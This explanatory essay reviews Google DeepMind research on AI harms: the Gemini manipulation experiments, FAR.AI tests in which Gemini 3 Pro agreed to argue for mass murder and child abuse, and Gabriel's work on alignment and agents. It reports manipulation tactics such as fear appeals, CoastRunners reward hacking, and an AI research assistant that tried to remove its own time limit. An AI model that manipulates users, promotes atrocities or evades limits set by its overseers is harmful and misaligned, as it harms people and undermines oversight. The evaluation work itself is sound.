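| Flipped belief | Both above cards | Both above cards | Explicit above cards and above non-explicit |
| Commitment in principle (petition or adviser) | Both above cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
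| Commitment of money | No significant difference | Both above cards | No significant difference |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This may be partly because the cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

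The most useful finding is that the model manipulated more often under explicit steering than under non-explicit steering, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any outcome in the policy experiments. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. A company that reduced the number of manipulative replies therefore could not assume that it had reduced the model's influence.

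Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

### How far the results reach

The experiments show that a model with a hidden goal can influence people, but not that manipulation caused the influence. The participants who read cards didn't have a conversation or use an AI, and no group talked to a model that argued openly and honestly. Those who talked to Gemini may have changed their minds because the conversation held their attention, or because Gemini gave good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success includes ordinary persuasion.

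The stakes were also low. Staking a dollar in a survey after a short chat with unfamiliar software is very different from moving a pension or talking to a companion chatbot for months. Any study using this method would have the same limit, because researchers can't ethically inflict serious losses. The researchers tested only Gemini, so they can't say whether it is unusually persuasive or whether the mismatch between frequency and success holds for competing models.

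The authors conclude that results from one region may not apply in another, which is plausible but needs a direct test. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these comparisons used the overall rates at which people changed their minds or acted, not the amount that Gemini added to the effect of the cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions and donate, with or without Gemini.

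In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) presented the work as the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world". In the same paragraph, King warned that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and this warning is a better guide to what the toolkit measures than the claim is. Google DeepMind released the materials for running the experiments, so other researchers can repeat them on other models.

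### What happened when FAR.AI asked Gemini to persuade

Six weeks before King's post, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, published a much worse result for the same model. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) had introduced their test, which measures whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it succeeds. One model is told to argue for a claim, a second plays the user, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade. The 600 claims range from the merits of cake to incitement to serious crimes.

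Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to promote mass murder, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. They used no special technique to get around its safeguards. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on the same topics, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none.

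Gemini complied about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting but about 25% on the high one, which makes it work through a problem for longer before answering. When the researchers removed two sentences that described the task as research and urged the model to try its hardest, it attempted persuasion in 75% of cases. FAR.AI also gave its instructions in the system prompt, where developers normally set up a model, so ordinary users of the Gemini app might have seen different results. Even 25% is bad for topics like these, and the results for GPT and Claude show that a company can do much better.

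Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that FAR.AI told Google about its first results, and that Google quickly began work on a solution. By August 2025, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme claims than earlier versions. The improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro.

King's post does not mention FAR.AI. It comes closest to a reply when it notes that the manipulation study did not cover safeguards on dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety, which the company tests separately. The note describes the study fairly but doesn't explain why those safeguards failed.

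FAR.AI's result is no less worrying because of Google DeepMind's finding that frequent manipulation does not reliably predict success. Even a tiny success rate would be serious on a topic like terrorism, and researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot can talk someone into it. The main thing they can measure on such topics is whether a model will try.

Kowal and colleagues also criticise Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which found no evidence that the model was better at manipulating people than its predecessor. They point out that the average odds of changing a belief had roughly doubled, but the margins of error were too wide for the test to establish a difference. Their criticism weakens Google's reassurance, but they go too far in calling greater effectiveness the most likely explanation, since the same margins also allow for little change.

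Research on manipulation affected how Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and informed the manipulation threshold in the Frontier Safety Framework. But the company released a model that failed a much simpler test, on a problem outsiders had already reported. The research seems to have influenced what the company measures more than what its models refuse to do.

### Likelihood, severity and extreme risks

The 2021 list is little help in deciding which harms to fix first. It includes both voice assistants with female names and models that write computer viruses, but doesn't estimate how likely or severe either harm is. The "observed" label doesn't make up for this, because a common harm can be mild compared with a catastrophic one that nobody has seen.

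Rauh and colleagues accept that researchers must not only identify harms but also measure their severity, their likelihood and how they affect different groups. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argued in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) that the field should learn from aerospace and drug development. They want measures that reflect real-world performance, regular revision of those measures, and institutions to maintain standards. This could eventually allow researchers to rank the harms, but for now the least-tested harms are the hardest to rank.

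A rough ranking is possible sooner. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it estimates the harm from scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls the estimates highly uncertain but uses them to set priorities. It could do the same for social harms.

Critics also object that research on bias and misinformation draws attention away from extreme risks. The 2021 paper did exclude superintelligence and any capability judged to be several years away, but it referred readers to other work on these as a division of labour, without dismissing the risks. Its list included help with cyberattacks and weapons, and it warned that people who overestimate a model may give up effective control over decisions.

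Weidinger, Isaac and others replied more fully in a 2024 report, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*. They argued that similar methods and institutions are useful for both established and emerging harms, so researchers studying the two should work together. The manipulation experiments support this, since the same method can inform both research on everyday chatbot use and the company's checks for severe harm.

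This is also the best guide to what Weidinger and Isaac think about AI risk. Both use "safety" to cover any danger or harm, from stereotypes to weapons, and both think that judging a system's safety requires studying the people around it. Isaac's role in the agreement with the UK AI Security Institute suggests that he takes the more technical risks seriously too. But even with shared methods, a laboratory still has to decide how to divide staff and money, and which harms to prioritize when it can't test everything before a launch.

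## Whose values an AI should follow: Gabriel on alignment and AI assistants

A company that decides which harms to fix first weighs some people's interests against others'. Gabriel's main subject is how to do that fairly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), he divides alignment into two problems. The technical problem is how to build a system that reliably acts on the values its developers give it, and the normative problem is which values those should be.

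Gabriel doubts that researchers can solve the technical problem first and add the values later, as some hope to, because the way developers build a system may limit the values they can give it. His example is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as possible. Reinforcement learning fits less well with a theory of rights, because a right forbids some acts even when they would raise total happiness. The argument is somewhat weaker now that developers can write a principle in plain language and train a language model to judge answers by it.

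Developers can't avoid the normative problem by having a system learn values from human behaviour. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out people who behave cruelly.

### Six things an AI could follow

Gabriel compares six possible targets for alignment. If a man with a gambling problem tells an AI assistant to get him £500 by tonight, the right response depends on which target the assistant is aligned with.

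| Target | What the assistant might do | Gabriel's objection to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Sell his car for £500 | Literal obedience can defeat the point of a request |
| Expressed intentions | Find a loan, and leave the car alone | People can intend things that are harmful or rest on a mistake |
| Revealed preferences | Find the loan and place his usual bet | Behaviour can reflect addiction or malice, and people who have had little may have learned to want little |
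| Informed preferences | Do what he would want if he knew the odds and reasoned well | A well-informed and logical person can still want to hurt himself or others |
| Interests | Help with his debts, perhaps using money from his sister's account | What is good for one person can wrong another |
| Values | Help with his debts, and leave his sister's money alone | Someone has to choose the values |

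Software has already failed in the way the first row describes. Researchers trained an agent to score points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

Gabriel prefers the last target because it can include the best of the others. A set of principles can let people direct a system while limiting what they can make it do to themselves or others. It can also protect animals and future generations, whom a user may not care about.

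### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel looks for principles for AI that people with different moralities could all accept as fair, each for their own reasons. He doesn't think developers should look for the correct moral theory and program it in. Even someone who found that theory could not expect to convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different moral beliefs and evidence does not settle their disagreements. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. A developer who built one morality into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, and Gabriel thinks this could become a form of domination.

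Human rights are one possible source of principles, with support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the most widely accepted rights are prohibitions, which don't specify which goals a system should pursue. People could also choose principles through voting and public debate, which would give the principles legitimacy. But someone must first decide who votes and how to count the votes, and economists have proved that no method of combining people's rankings meets every reasonable condition.

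The third route is Rawls's veil of ignorance. In this thought experiment, people choose the principles for their society without knowing what position they will hold in it or what moral beliefs they will have. They can't favour the rich, or one religion, because they might turn out to be poor or to hold another faith. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, and suggests more tentatively that they would want it under human control. They might also want it to benefit the worst-off. The strongest form of this requirement is very demanding, because an AI would have to benefit the poorest people in the world to count as aligned.

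### Testing the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), with Gabriel as last author, tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. They recruited 2,508 British residents for five online experiments and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees from separate fields, some with many more trees than others. The researchers promised a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest. The other three players were bots, though in most of the experiments the researchers said they were people. An AI assistant would also collect trees for the group, and the participant chose its rule, which was either to help the players with the worst fields or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. A control group learned which field they had before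 choosing, while the others chose behind the veil and found out afterwards.

The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing the rule that helps the worst-off. For example, if half the control group had chosen that rule, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% chose it behind the veil.

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, described in words and charts | 209 | 9.3 |
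| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 776 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants moved a figure around a live game | 707 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5 | The rules were called "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | No significant effect |

The larger studies give more reliable estimates. The estimate for study 1 is very imprecise, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 37.6.

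The researchers then gave everyone a random new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people whose old rule had helped them but would now leave them out. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stayed with that rule, compared with 30% in the control group. The veil had no similar effect on the other rule, which 29% kept in the veil group and 33% kept in the control group.

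Some earlier researchers had suspected that people behind the veil are just protecting themselves against bad luck. Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil in study 1, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have used "fairness" to describe a choice they had made on other grounds.

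People who don't know their own position are more willing to pick a rule that helps the worst-off, and more willing to keep it when it works against them. This doesn't establish that the rule is right for AI. Participants had only two options, although earlier experiments had found support for mixed rules that guarantee everyone a minimum. The wording may also matter, since the effect was not significant in study 5, which replaced the descriptions with letters, though that study was small enough to miss a real effect. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that the team had tested only a harvesting scenario and that it would be good to repeat the work in other regions and cultures.

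The veil doesn't always lead people to put the worst-off first. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that the veil made people more likely to favour the greater good in a series of moral dilemmas. The two results are compatible because the veil is a way of choosing, and what people choose behind it depends on the decision they face. So a developer can't take the rule from the tree game and apply it to a self-driving car.

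The experiments also differ from the problem Gabriel wanted to solve. Rawls's veil hides people's moral beliefs as well as their position, whereas these participants knew what they believed. The experiments dealt with self-interest, but a devout Catholic and an atheist who did not know which fields they would get could still disagree about what an assistant should tell a teenager about abortion.

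### What an assistant owes to people who aren't its user

Gabriel and Ghazavi pointed out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that most technical work on alignment assumes one person and one machine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 274-page report led by Gabriel, defines an assistant as a system that acts in line with its user's expectations in one or more areas of life. But it treats alignment as a relation between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at the expense of another.

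Suppose a user wants to go out to dinner on Saturday but hasn't decided what to eat. The assistant books tables at six restaurants and cancels five of the bookings an hour before. It has followed the instruction, understood the intention and served the user's interests. But five restaurants have lost money, and some people stayed at home because the restaurants seemed full. The assistant has done nothing wrong if we consider only it and the user, but on the four-party account it has favoured its user at the expense of society.

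The account also applies to other faults in the same assistant. If restaurants pay the developer for bookings, the assistant may steer the user towards the ones that pay most, which favours the developer over the user. An assistant that refused to book any popular restaurant, in case someone else wanted the table, would unfairly favour society over its user. But the account can't determine how many bookings are too many. Two might be acceptable and six might not, and the word "disproportionately" doesn't define a limit. Korinek and Balwit also separate a system's service to its operator from the costs it imposes on others. They think dealing with those costs requires governance, which means enforcing existing norms and designing new ones for AI.

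The dinner example also shows why the 2024 report treats coordination between assistants as a separate problem. If everyone's assistant books six tables, the restaurants fill up with reservations that no one will use, and most users are worse off than if no assistant had made extra bookings. A developer who tested each assistant alone would miss this problem because each one would work well.

The report's other main concerns are about the user. A human-like voice or personality can lead people to confide in an assistant and depend on it, so the authors want users to be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. They also distinguish trust in an assistant's competence from trust that it is on the user's side. An assistant could be excellent at finding flights while favouring an airline that pays its developer, and its skill might keep the user from suspecting this. The authors worry about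 manipulation too, because an assistant that someone has used for years may have learned which appeals that person finds hard to resist. The 2026 manipulation study could not test this because it used short chats between Gemini and people it had no history with.

### Competing claims, and agents at work

In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling of Google criticise two popular standards for AI: that a system should follow human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They object that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, and that both have the wrong kind of justification because they don't take seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. On their view, alignment means treating people's claims fairly, under principles that come from a fair process. Being helpful to the diner doesn't settle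 how to weigh the diner's claim to convenience against the restaurant's claim to customers who turn up and other people's claim to a chance of a table.

Later that year, Gabriel and three colleagues wrote a comment for *Nature*, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). As a more practical starting point, they propose that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. This is one of the few rules in Gabriel's work that an engineer could start applying immediately. But booking six tables is legal, and Gabriel and his colleagues accept that the law is often ambiguous or doesn't address a case at all. They want agents to take account of users' well-being and society's norms as well as the wishes of users and developers.

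They also discuss ordinary mistakes. A lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for comments, and the assistant sends it outside the firm because nobody said the brief was only for the in-house team. An assistant that asked about every detail would avoid this but be too annoying to use. The authors suggest that agents check in before high-stakes decisions, keep logs of their actions, and operate under a system of redress for people they harm.

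Their other example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose makers changed its model and restricted erotic role play in 2023. Many users were reportedly devastated. The authors conclude that developers have a duty of care to people who invest emotionally in a product and should be clear about how long the product will last.

The comment ends by calling for long trials with real users, secure permission systems, and industry-wide incident reporting. These measures soon became more urgent. By March 2026, Undark (2026) was describing agents with lasting memory and broad permissions, run by people who often did not understand the security implications.

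Gabriel takes the technical dangers of AI seriously, including systems that may exceed their overseers' abilities. The *Nature* comment describes an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite the code to remove a time limit, and warns that agents might deceive the people who test them. But Gabriel treats safety as a minimum, because a system that its owners control perfectly could still help them dominate other people. Neither the 2020 paper nor the *Nature* comment estimates the chance of a catastrophe. Gabriel also sees benefits, and told *Scientific American* that agents could free people from mundane tasks to focus on relationships and personal growth.

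### Living with disagreement about AI consciousness

Gabriel's latest work applies the same approach to whether AI is conscious, a question on which agreement looks especially unlikely. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that scientists lean cautiously towards the view that current AI systems are not conscious, while the public is increasingly ready to say they are. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that philosophers and neuroscientists are unlikely to reach a broad consensus soon, because nobody can observe consciousness from the outside.

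In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) ask how a society could handle the dispute over AI consciousness well. They expect some people to form emotional bonds with AI systems and conclude that the systems are conscious, while others find the idea absurd. They propose continuing public deliberation, which might reveal policies that both sides support for different reasons. For instance, both might want to stop companies from building chatbots that beg users not to leave, one side because the chatbot might be suffering and the other because the begging manipulates people. Where no such policy exists, the two sides might reach a compromise. Bales and Gabriel admit that deliberation is slow and hard to keep going, and think it needs mutual respect and what they call "democratic hope".

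This is a sensible plan for a dispute between people. It is less reassuring if some AI systems turn out to be conscious, because they would have the most at stake but no part in the compromise.

### Whether fair principles can do the job

The most obvious doubt, which Gabriel himself raised in 2020, is whether people will ever agree on the principles. A survey of 84 codes of AI ethics had found that they were converging on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed over what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that talk of a consensus might be premature.

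Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that current methods don't solve the problem of moral disagreement. Developers may collect moral judgements from the public, train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or have it follow written principles. But if a self-driving car using such a model protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, they say, a pedestrian who objects has no good reason to accept that decision, because nobody has shown that the model is a moral expert and the process that shaped it has no democratic authority.

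Schuster and Kilov are closer to Gabriel than this might suggest, because they think an agreed and fair procedure could supply the missing authority. Their criticism applies more strongly to the industry's practice than to his theory. People also disagree about procedures, though, and Gabriel has not yet shown one that opposing sides accept. Bales and Gabriel are willing to settle for compromise, which is more realistic than hoping for consensus, but a compromise may only reflect which side had more power.

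An engineer might also object that fair principles don't settle what to train a model to do. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely settle how to apply them, citing evidence that in a substantial share of training examples the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. In practice, the annotators who compare a model's answers during training have to decide. When a patient asks about a frightening diagnosis, for example, annotators may disagree about whether to put honesty or calming the patient first. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) warns that this unexamined freedom could lead to "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles gives a false impression that a system is ethical.

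Gabriel's 2020 paper does require that a fair process produce detailed guidance, but it doesn't provide that guidance. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that impartial deliberation could guide a system's own moral reasoning as well as the choice of principles. An engineer would then need fewer rules, but would have to check the system's judgement instead. So the complaint is mostly right, but it also applies to rival proposals, since "follow the user's intentions" and "be harmless" need interpreting too.

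The last objection, which Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) make in *Desired behaviors*, is that talk of alignment turns the political question of who decides how AI should behave into an ethical and technical one. They add that its keenest promoters are the companies that stand to profit. Gabriel agrees that the question is political. He and Weidinger told Nautilus, in *Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, that everyone affected should have a say. In an essay on justice and AI, Gabriel argues that some AI systems must meet a standard of public justification and that their effects on the worst-off need particular attention.

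But a philosopher on the staff can't make the company hold a vote or obey its result. Rawls's theory may not bind the company either, because his principles apply to a society's basic institutions, and philosophers dispute whether these include private corporations, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains.

The veil experiments tested a proposal from the 2020 paper, so this work's effect on research is easier to document than its effect on products. TIME's 2024 profile *Iason Gabriel* predicted that the assistants report would influence how Google designs its AI systems and the rules that govern them. That prediction is weaker evidence than the company's account of AlphaFold, which names a decision that outside advice changed. To show a similar effect on Gemini, Google would have to name a feature and explain what its staff changed because of the report.
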